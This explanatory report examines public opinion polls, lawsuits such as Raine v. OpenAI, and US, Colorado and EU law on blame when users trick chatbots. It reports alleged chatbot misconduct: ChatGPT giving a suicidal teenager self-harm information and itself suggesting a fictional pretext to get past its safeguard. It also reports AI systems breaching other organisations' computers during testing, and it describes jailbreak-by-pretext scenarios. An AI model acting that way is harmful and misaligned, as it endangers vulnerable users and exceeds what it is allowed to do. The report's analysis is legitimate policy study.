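The survey also covered political deepfakes. A robocall with a fake voice of President Biden had just told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. Among voters, 84% wanted companies in general to be liable when people use their models to make fake political content, but only 66% would hold ElevenLabs liable for the New Hampshire call, which was made with its voice software. A law making companies liable for political deepfakes had 70% support.

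People may be more willing to hold an industry liable than a particular firm, though the poll questions differ in other ways. The AI Policy Institute claims that more than 80% would hold ElevenLabs liable, but that figure seems to be for companies in general.

### Leaving all responsibility with users

The AI Policy Institute does not appear to have repeated the virus question. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the closest recent one, in which 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 chose between two approaches to regulation. Under "No regulation", "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models", and the companies that make them would face no new rules. Under "Regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using them to create bioweapons. Voters preferred the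 second approach by 78% to 8%.

The 2024 question was about who should be liable after a harm, while the later one was mainly about whether to have rules beforehand, so the change from 13% to 8% doesn't show that support for blaming only the user has fallen. As with the polls on undressed images, people can want a guardrail and still blame only the user, and voters who held both views would have had to choose the second approach in the later poll.

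The institute used the same sentence about users in three other questions, each with a different alternative.

| Alternative to leaving all responsibility with users | Chose to leave it with users | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Local data centres, with guardrails on their AI | 6% | 73% |
| Required guardrails on the most advanced models | 8% | 78% |
| A temporary ban on building more powerful AI | 17% | 63% |
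| No new local data centres | 21% | 57% |

The share ranged from 6% to 21% because people were reacting to the alternatives in each question. The same people answered all four questions, so their opinion of users can hardly explain the range. None of these figures measures how many Americans think users should bear all the responsibility.

The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that most policy questions set each option against its strongest objection. The guardrails question, however, gave voters no reason to hold only users responsible, although the industry has offered several. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes one from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who points out that a company making electric motors cannot guarantee that nobody will use one in a bomb. That argument might have won some voters over, but probably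 not enough to close a 70-point gap.

### Naming one party or several

In August 2026, YouGov asked Britons about a case with no manipulating user. AI systems had reportedly gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers while companies were testing them internally. People chose who bore the most responsibility:

| Party | Share of Britons |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
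| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

Fewer people chose the company here than in the American virus question, even though no outsider had misused the AI. The countries and harms differ, but the answer options probably explain much of the gap. American respondents could hold the company liable without excusing the individual, while British respondents had to name one party. The researchers and engineers presumably worked for the company, so about 70% of British respondents placed the main responsibility inside the company.

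When people can rate companies and users separately, they assign them almost equal responsibility. The American Press Institute reports how many Americans think various groups bear "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of responsibility for spreading misinformation. Its figures appear to come from the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), a survey of 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers in February 2026.

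| Group | Democrats who hold it responsible | Republicans who hold it responsible |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 58% | 47% |
| AI users | 56% | 46% |
| Social media companies | 64% | 53% |
| Politicians | 75% | 65% |

The gap between AI companies and AI users is one or two points in either party, which is too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size. A question that allowed only one answer could have hidden this near tie.

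Still, "AI users" includes people who share a chatbot's mistake in good faith as well as people who set out to deceive. If the question had been only about deliberate deceivers, respondents would probably have assigned more responsibility to users than to companies. The question was also about *spreading* misinformation, which users do more directly than the companies that build the models.

Rankings can also mislead, because an option that few people put first may still be many people's second or third choice. For *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,000 American adults from 6 to 16 March 2026 and asked them to rank four options in answer to "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" Only 12% gave first place to the platform where the content appeared, while 32% ranked it second, 34% third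 and 21% last.

These figures don't support the headline. Nearly half of the respondents ranked the platform first or second, and its average position was 2.6, compared with 2.5 for a party ranked at random. The platform's positions also don't show which party people blamed most, so they don't show how people divide blame between an AI company and a user.

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 45% of the same respondents disagreed that an AI system that generates false and harmful political content should count as "an autonomous speaker" with free-speech protection rather than as a tool that humans use. Another 23% agreed, and 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. Calling the system a tool implies that some human should answer for what it produces, but the responsibility could fall on the user who typed the request or the company that built the tool.

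### When "responsible" means having to pay

In polls about liability, large majorities usually favor holding companies liable, but the person harmed is often the user. In 2025, The Argument, an American magazine, found that 79% of voters thought companies "definitely" or "probably" should be liable for a chatbot's advice if following it leads to harm. A person who follows bad advice is closer to a victim than to a manipulator, so this result is weak evidence of how voters would treat a company if someone tricked its chatbot into helping him hurt somebody else.

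Support was lower when the question offered an alternative. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults from 6 to 11 September, and the advocacy group Demand Progress published the results in October. Of those polled, 59% thought that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold developers or deployers liable, while 20% thought that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The rest were unsure.

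The first option describes an AI that misleads the person who gets hurt, and the second describes one that helps someone hurt other people. Neither fits a respondent who thinks patients should be able to sue over bad medical advice but that a terrorist alone should answer for a weapon. Respondents who wanted some limits on liability also had to accept protecting companies in a case as frightening as terrorism, so the 20% probably understates support for milder limits.

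*AI Principles* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to measuring whether people think a company should be held responsible when a new jailbreak succeeds despite its precautions. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. In this poll on its principles, 1,004 likely voters chose between two statements on 19 and 20 February 2026. One began "People and companies that build AI must be responsible for harms it causes", and the other began "Accountability should focus on real negligence and fraud". Respondents preferred the first by 72% to 15%.

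Taken literally, the first statement would make even the careful company liable. But each statement was a short paragraph that also raised other issues, with the first calling for honest reporting of failures and the second for light oversight. Later in the survey, 73% agreed that developers and deployers should be liable for defects, false claims about what their systems can do, and inadequate safety controls. Under that narrower rule, a company with adequate controls might not be liable. Almost the same share of voters backed each rule, so most were probably expressing a general wish to hold companies to account rather than a preference between the two.

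The Argument accepts that the company's responsibility is less clear if someone retrains a model on his own computer to misuse it, but adds that nearly everyone uses AI through an app or website that the company controls. A jailbreak falls between ordinary use and retraining, because the user defeats a safeguard while the company still runs the system. No poll seems to have tested whether the public distinguishes between these cases.

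### When "responsible" means being in charge

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) reports a survey of 2,840 registered voters. Asked who should be "primarily responsible" for the safety of AI, 43% chose the companies developing it, 28% the government and 26% an independent body; users were not an option. Because the question is about prevention, choosing companies can be a sign of trust in them.

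Someone who wants companies to pay for every harm they cause might still choose the government here because she does not trust companies to supervise themselves. The answers fit this reading. People who had voted in a primary election were less likely than others to choose companies (37% against 46%), and they were also the group most in favor of significant regulation. The 43% who chose companies therefore cannot be compared with the 56% of Britons who held the company most responsible for the break-ins.

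People are more likely to mention users when they can answer in their own words. When Li and colleagues asked Americans in August 2025 who should address the potential harms of generative AI, many named users and the public as well as government and industry. About 85% of the participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew study, and this familiarity may have made them more aware of what users can do.

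In an earlier American survey by David and others, which Li and colleagues cite, participants judged who should help to govern AI. They generally assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and to individuals than to corporations. This need not contradict the liability polls, because a person can think that citizens and governments should set the rules and that companies should pay when they break them. "Individuals" also need not mean people who misuse AI.

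When questions about prevention mention misuse, clear majorities expect companies to prepare for it. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 71% of likely voters supported and 13% opposed a bill requiring safety tests before release, including tests to ensure that "bad actors" cannot weaponise the most powerful systems. Pollsters had told them that opponents thought the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control. In the institute's 2024 survey, 79% wanted companies to test that their models could not help create viruses, 12 points more than the share who would hold the company liable if someone used a model that way.

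In the path model of blame, these answers concern obligation. They do not show whether people would excuse a company that had run the tests but failed to catch one trick.

### Sponsors with a stake

Most of the polls on liability come from organisations that want AI companies to face more of it. The AI Policy Institute says it exists to advocate for oversight of AI and that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute also campaign on AI policy, and The Argument published its poll in an article in favour of suing AI companies. None of the polls described here comes from an AI company or trade group, which might have asked whether a firm should pay for a crime committed by a stranger who broke the firm's rules.

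A poll's sponsor is not always clear. Verasight (2026) says that clients submitted all the questions in its March survey, but the published results name only Verasight as the sponsor. News organisations and journalism schools run the Media Insight Project, which gives it a different kind of stake, since its question on misinformation also asked about the news media. Only 35% of respondents put much responsibility on local news.

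Wording affects poll results even when no sponsor has slanted the question. Williams (2024) reports in *Poll* that 77% of American voters wanted platforms to remove "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery" once someone reports it, but 87% did when the question called the images "sexually explicit digital forgeries".

Still, sponsorship probably doesn't explain the majority support for liability. In the British poll, which had no obvious campaigning sponsor, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems. That is within the American range of 59% to 79% on AI liability in general. British respondents could choose several measures, so they could support liability without giving up regulation or outside audits. It is therefore fairly well established that most people favor company liability for ordinary failures, but the size of the majority depends too much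 on the question to be worth quoting alone.

### Democrats and Republicans

Most American voters in both parties want companies held responsible for AI harm. In 2024, 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans supported making companies liable for political deepfakes. In 2026, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred guardrails to leaving all responsibility with users. The Argument found similar support for liability among Trump and Harris voters.

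The partisan gap is larger for misinformation, but it isn't specific to AI companies. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to hold AI companies responsible (by 11 points), as well as AI users (by 10) and politicians (by 10). They seem more willing to hold anyone responsible for misinformation, and there is no sign that they would shift blame from the user to the company.

Republicans are more willing to leave responsibility with users when the alternative is drastic. When the alternative was guardrails, 9% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats chose to leave responsibility with users. When it was a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 24% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats did, while 56% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats supported the ban. The AI Policy Institute writes that the widest partisan gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls, but its figures show a 17-point gap in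 support for the ban.

The parties may also agree because neither has campaigned much on the issue. The Argument says AI liability could well become partisan, and its writer recalls once thinking that COVID-19 did not seem very polarised yet.

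## Raine v. OpenAI: user misuse as a defence in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that his misuse of the chatbot had at least contributed to it.

OpenAI says Adam disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, which would be closer to user manipulation than most of the Grok requests were. But Adam was also the person who died, so blaming the user means blaming the victim. No trial has tested either side's account.

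### What the family alleges about ChatGPT's design

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By March 2025, his parents say, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, attribute this to the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using, which remembered personal details by default, used humanlike expressions of sympathy and tended to flatter. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother, gave him information about ways to end his life and offered to help him write a farewell note.

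They also allege that OpenAI weakened its own rules about such conversations:

| Date | OpenAI's guidance on self-harm, as the family's lawyers quote it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. |
| May 2024 | It should help users "feel heard and understood", point them to support and not "change or quit the conversation". |
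| February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content. It falls under a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations". |

The family describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. They also acknowledge that the 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The documents therefore don't show that OpenAI decided to allow what ChatGPT allegedly did. They are better evidence that OpenAI chose to keep these conversations going, which gave the model more chances to break the remaining rule.

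OpenAI had a reason for letting these conversations continue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of its safety team told the *New York Times* that users find it jarring when a chatbot ends a conversation about suicide. Ending it might also leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. But a company has options between ending a conversation and letting it go on for hours. The family cites a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately tell such users that it is not human and direct them to people who can help.

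The family's claims about testing bear more directly on the misuse defence. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when OpenAI tested it with single questions. In tests with longer conversations, which OpenAI published in August 2025, the figure was 73.5%. OpenAI wrote on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If a safeguard becomes less reliable because a conversation is long, the user may not have done anything to defeat it.

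### What OpenAI says

OpenAI's answer, filed on 25 November 2025, argues mainly about causation. Insurance Journal (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said he had described asking trusted people for help and being ignored, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

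OpenAI offers the misuse defence as a fallback. It argues that, if anything can count as the cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. In the filing, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI also calls his use "unauthorized", "unintended" and "unforeseeable".

The misuse argument could help OpenAI in three ways. A jury might decide that Adam's conduct, not the product, caused his death. It might also decide that the product was not defective, because the California rule the family relies on requires a product to be safe when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Or it might find both sides at fault and reduce the award. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defences, along with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

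Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* describes three rules that OpenAI says Adam broke, only one of which is about manipulation.

| Rule | Does breaking it involve manipulation? | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 18 need a parent's consent | No | ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16, and OpenAI did not verify ages |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | No, since a plain question could break it | OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in such conversations |
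| No bypassing of safeguards | Yes | ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext he used |

The first two rules only weakly support the defence. Teenagers commonly ignore age rules, and a ban on asking about self-harm is hard to reconcile with instructions on how ChatGPT should respond when people bring it up.

Whether OpenAI enforced its rules also matters. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect after Adam's death states that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations. If they are right, OpenAI is relying in court on rules it did little to enforce while he was alive.

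The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI programmed it to act, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

### The fictional pretexts

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers say Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings. His family doesn't deny that he used a pretext. They quote an exchange in which ChatGPT offered crisis resources, Adam said he was "building a character", and ChatGPT then gave him the information.

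The two sides disagree about where the pretext came from and how much it mattered. According to the family, ChatGPT had just told Adam Raine that it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and that it was also there for him if he was asking for personal reasons. Edelson and colleagues argue that this reply taught him how to get round the safeguard and showed that ChatGPT recognised he was probably asking for personal reasons.

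If the quotation is accurate, it badly weakens the claim that this use was unforeseeable, because ChatGPT itself suggested the excuse. OpenAI could still say that it never meant ChatGPT to do so, but that would mean admitting that the safeguard was faulty.

The family also says that ChatGPT often helped Adam when he gave no pretext. They allege that he was open about his purpose in his last conversation, and that ChatGPT replied, "I know what you’re asking, and I won’t look away from it."

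Both accounts could be true, because Adam may have hidden his intentions on some nights and stated them on others. A jury would then have to decide which of ChatGPT's answers contributed to his death. If those answers came after he had stated his intentions, his earlier pretexts would do very little to explain why ChatGPT gave them.

The full transcripts should show how often Adam Raine used a false story. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

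### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Murphy's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' lawsuit with similar ones from across California. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 of them and reports that the judge paused them all until the court assigned a trial judge. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

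As of early December 2026, no court appears to have accepted or rejected OpenAI's misuse defence, though orders in cases like these can go unreported. Because the cases are coordinated, a ruling in one could influence how the parties argue or settle the others.

In the best-known earlier suit, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge rejected the company's free-speech argument and let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will divide the fault. The free-speech argument differs from the misuse defence because it would protect a company even if the user had followed every rule.

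### When the user harms other people

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims by September. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the newest lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

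OpenAI has sought dismissal on different grounds. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued in September that any lawsuits belonged in British Columbia. In December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behaviour, saying the chatbot refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

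Either side can use these numbers. Someone who hears that ChatGPT refused 1,800 times may conclude that OpenAI's safeguard mostly worked, or may ask why so many refusals to one person did not lead the company to do more. The 100 referrals in Adam's case raise the same problem. Repeatedly saying that its product recognised the danger also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known.

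OpenAI makes a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A company should find it easier to shift blame to the user in the shooting cases, because a killer is the obvious culprit and many people will not want to blame Adam at all. But if a jury put part of the fault on Adam, it could directly reduce his parents' award, whereas a shooter's victims have usually done nothing that could reduce what a company owes them.

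Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His family says ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him. A federal suit over the deaths is going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the allegation is true, Soelberg was not manipulating ChatGPT, because he seems to have believed what he told it.

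### How the press reacted

Several technology and gaming outlets were hostile to the misuse defence. Futurism called it "a shocking argument", and PC Gamer found it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on "he broke the TOS" (terms of service). Other coverage was more neutral. Insurance Journal led with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing".

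The critics mostly objected to the terms-of-service argument, which is easier to ridicule than the causation argument because hardly anyone thinks breaking a website's rules makes a teenager responsible for his own death. OpenAI might have met less hostility if it had relied only on Adam's earlier history and the referrals, though some people would have found that distasteful too.

The Center for Humane Technology says in its *Litigation Case Study* that the lawsuit drew immediate national and international coverage and has helped build support for regulating AI. The group uses the family's story in its own campaigns, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

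Headlines and campaigns are a poor measure of public opinion. The Argument's poll on harmful chatbot advice suggests that many people would sympathise with the Raines. But voters in that poll did not hear about a user who had got past a warning or a company that had recommended help 100 times.

### Users who choose and companies that stay in control

The best argument for OpenAI is that no safeguard can stop a determined person. Novelists have good reasons to ask about suicide, and a chatbot usually cannot check whether someone is writing a novel. If a company had to pay whenever a user got past its safeguards with a false story, it might refuse to discuss suicide with anyone, including people who find it easier to confide in a machine first. The company also cannot make the user's choices for him, such as whether to call the number the chatbot gives him.

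Watching users more closely also has drawbacks. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Many people would be less honest with a chatbot if they thought it might call the police.

The main argument against OpenAI is that it keeps control of ChatGPT after releasing it. A carmaker usually does not see how a car is used after selling it, but ChatGPT runs on systems that OpenAI controls, so the company can scan messages, change the model's instructions and close an account while the harm is still developing. In April 2026, for example, it suspended the account of an alleged stalker. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge then kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company.

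The Raines allege that OpenAI was already monitoring Adam's messages and that its systems flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with over 90% confidence. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, because ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted text.

Some of the plaintiffs' figures are less persuasive. They say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but any reply that named a suicide helpline would presumably add to that total. They also say that OpenAI's system scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk. That was a bad failure, but it also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was less capable than the plaintiffs claim elsewhere in the complaint.

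Even so, OpenAI could have foreseen that some users would be suicidal teenagers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and even a small fraction of its users a year earlier would have included many people in crisis. The company could have known that it needed safeguards for people like Adam without predicting what he would do.

The argument from control is much stronger when the danger builds up over months in one account than when somebody opens a new account, tells one convincing lie and leaves. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. This suggests OpenAI could have done more earlier, though it doesn't prove that these measures would have saved Adam.

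### Is a distressed teenager a manipulator?

Adam did manipulate ChatGPT in a narrow sense. If his parents' own account is right, he told it a false story to get past a safeguard, which fits the definition of a jailbreak. But how much he is blamed should depend on his reasons, as it should for a tester who jailbreaks a chatbot to report a flaw.

The man who lied to a chatbot until it wrote threats wanted to frighten somebody, whereas Adam Raine meant no harm to anyone else. According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and stop him. He was also 16 and in crisis, and most people expect less judgement from a child in that state than from a healthy adult.

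When a suicidal teenager carries on after a refusal, it mostly shows how much danger he is in. His persistence therefore makes him look more in need of protection, whereas the same persistence would make a criminal look guiltier.

A pretext can still reduce what a company should have known. If an adult with no history of distress gave a convincing professional reason for asking, OpenAI could fairly say that nobody would have recognised the risk. Adam's alleged pretext was much less convincing because he had already told ChatGPT repeatedly that he was suicidal. A careful person who had read those messages would not have believed he was only asking about a fictional character.

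Jurors may accept OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors put most of the fault on a man who ignored a chatbot's warning to see a doctor, and OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. But the man in that study was careless about a diet and could blame only himself and a friend. Adam's parents can argue that ChatGPT also told him how to get round its warnings.

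## Laws on whether a user's conduct reduces the company's liability

Lawmakers and judges have already dealt with arguments like OpenAI's misuse defence, but their rules differ so much that, after the same jailbreak, a company might owe nothing under one rule and almost the whole loss under another.

Suppose a man with a grudge asks a chatbot for a program to shut off the heating in a woman's holiday home in midwinter. The chatbot refuses, but writes the program after he says he is a security engineer testing his own house. The pipes freeze and burst, and repairs cost $100,000. The woman never changed the heating system's factory password. She sues the man, who has no money, and the company that built and runs the chatbot. The court finds the man 70% at fault, the company 25% and the woman 5%.

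The company's 25% assumes that it was careless in some way, for instance by leaving a known trick unfixed for months.

### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

In the United States, state courts make most of the law on compensation for harm, so the details vary by state. The woman could claim that the company was negligent or that its chatbot was a defective product, although courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product.

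Either way, the company cannot limit its responsibility to the uses it intended. Courts expect carmakers to design for crashes, although cars aren't meant to crash, because some drivers are bound to have them. Likewise, a chatbot company has to consider users who lie. It would struggle to argue that the man's request was unforeseeable, because it had trained the chatbot to refuse it.

The company could also argue that the man's crime was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the link between the company's carelessness and the damage. Under the modern rule, a crime usually does not break that link if it is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can still be liable when a burglar comes in through that door. The chatbot's refusal is a similar safeguard, since it is meant to stop people like the man.

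Much would then depend on how specifically the court describes what happened. The company would argue that nobody could have predicted this exact conversation, while the woman would describe it more generally, as a user lying about his job to get harmful code. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about, which favours her. The company would have a better argument that it took reasonable care. If it tested its safeguard thoroughly and promptly fixed known ways around it, it was not negligent, however much damage the man did.

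The woman also has a stronger legal claim because the user damaged a house. If he had used the chatbot to swindle her out of $100,000, many American courts would hesitate to make a company that was only negligent pay, because they restrict claims for purely financial loss.

### Who pays when the user has no money

Once a court finds the company at fault, how much the company owes depends on the state's rules for dividing the loss. Nguyen and colleagues describe the main rules.

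| Rule | Most the company would owe |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $95,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $25,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 |

Under comparative fault, which applies in the first three rows, the woman's 5% reduces her award to $95,000. If each defendant pays only its own share, she collects $25,000 from the company and never sees the man's $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the company pays her the full $95,000 and can try to recover $70,000 from him. Under contributory negligence, her unchanged password ends her claim against the company. (It would traditionally not protect the man, because he acted deliberately.)

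Blaming the user can save a company far more money in some states than in others. Suppose the company's lawyers convince the jury that the man was devious enough to deserve 90% of the blame and the company only 5%. Where each defendant pays its own share, this saves the company $20,000. Under joint and several liability it saves nothing, because the company still owes $95,000 and gains only a larger claim against a man with no money.

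The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, covers almost exactly this situation. It makes a defendant who fails to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own. In a state that follows this rule, the company could owe $95,000 even if defendants normally pay only their own shares.

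### California: no blaming the machine

After its chatbot promised a customer a discount, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal sided with the customer. Schneier (2026) uses the case in *AI and Liability* to argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

California does not let defendants blame an AI system for acting on its own. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to users as well as companies, so a user sued over a program cannot defend himself by saying that a chatbot wrote it. The section was created by AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly passed the bill's final version by 78 votes to 0, according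 to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

AB 316 still lets defendants argue misuse by presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The bill as first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), had no clause allowing this evidence, and legislators added one before the final vote. The law firm Baker Botts calls the statute's ban "narrow but targeted". OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case, about what caused Adam's death and whether he misused ChatGPT, are the kind the statute still allows.

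AB 316 would do little to weaken the company's defense in the invented case. The company could not tell the jury that the chatbot wrote the program on its own, but it could still say that the man tricked the chatbot into writing it. AB 316 matters more when an AI system deletes a customer's files after an innocent request, because its maker has no manipulative user to blame.

California's older rule costs the company more. It makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as repair bills. The company may tell the jury about the man's lies and still owe $95,000, unless those lies show that the company was not at fault.

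Schneier's comparison with human agents also leaves the question open. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness, but an employee deceived by a skilled liar may not have been careless. A court applying the comparison would have to decide whether a careful programmer would have believed the man's story.

### Colorado: what the developer intended

The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, comes closer to a misuse defence, but only for discrimination claims. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When such a decision leads to a discrimination claim, courts must determine how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The section on fault creates no new joint and several liability.

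A "deployer" here is a business such as an employer that uses hiring software. The invented case falls outside the law because a man who sabotages somebody's heating is not a deployer. Suppose an employer buys a chatbot whose developer forbids using it to choose staff. The chatbot refuses to screen out older applicants, but the employer tricks it into doing so, and one of them loses a job worth $100,000. The developer would not be liable under this section, because it had not intended, documented or marketed the chatbot for that use.

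That is a different test from foreseeability. A developer may know that some employers will misuse its product and still avoid liability under this section, as long as it didn't sell or configure the product for that purpose. The law does require developers of covered systems to tell deployers about known harmful uses. It also preserves other liability under state law, so the rejected applicant could still try an ordinary product liability claim.

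Colorado's law gives a usage policy some legal force. Its definition of decision-making technology excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. Critics ridiculed OpenAI for citing its terms of service against a dead teenager, but a similar term could help a company in Colorado when the user is a business that should have read it.

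### The European Union: a third party's act changes nothing

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the woman her best chance. It applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot on the market by then stays under older rules, and courts may have to decide when an update makes it a new product. A correction in May moved the cutoff forward by one day. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

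The directive counts software as a product and, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The woman would not have to prove that the company was careless. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. *Damage.* Her house counts as damaged property, provided she doesn't use it exclusively for business. Money lost in a scam would not count by itself, though national law might still cover it.
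2. *Defect.* She must show that the chatbot lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers its "reasonably foreseeable use", among other things.
3. *Causation.* She must show that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this or the defect excessively hard to prove, the court can presume it once she has shown that it is likely.
4. *The man's act.* The company's liability does not fall because a third party also caused the damage.
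5. *Her own fault.* A court may reduce the award because of her unchanged password.

If the court deducts 5%, the company owes $95,000. It can try to recover money from the man under national law, but it cannot use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

The fourth step is the clearest rejection in any of these laws of the defence that "the user tricked it". The directive's preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity weakness, which is close to a jailbreak. The company has a stronger defence at the second step, where it can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot that users can never deceive. The directive's articles refer to foreseeable "use" without mentioning misuse, so a court could also doubt whether deliberate abuse counts as foreseeable use.

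A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would help a company that faced a truly new jailbreak, but not one that had left a known trick unfixed, because the relevant period includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. The person suing can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the chatbot was defective.

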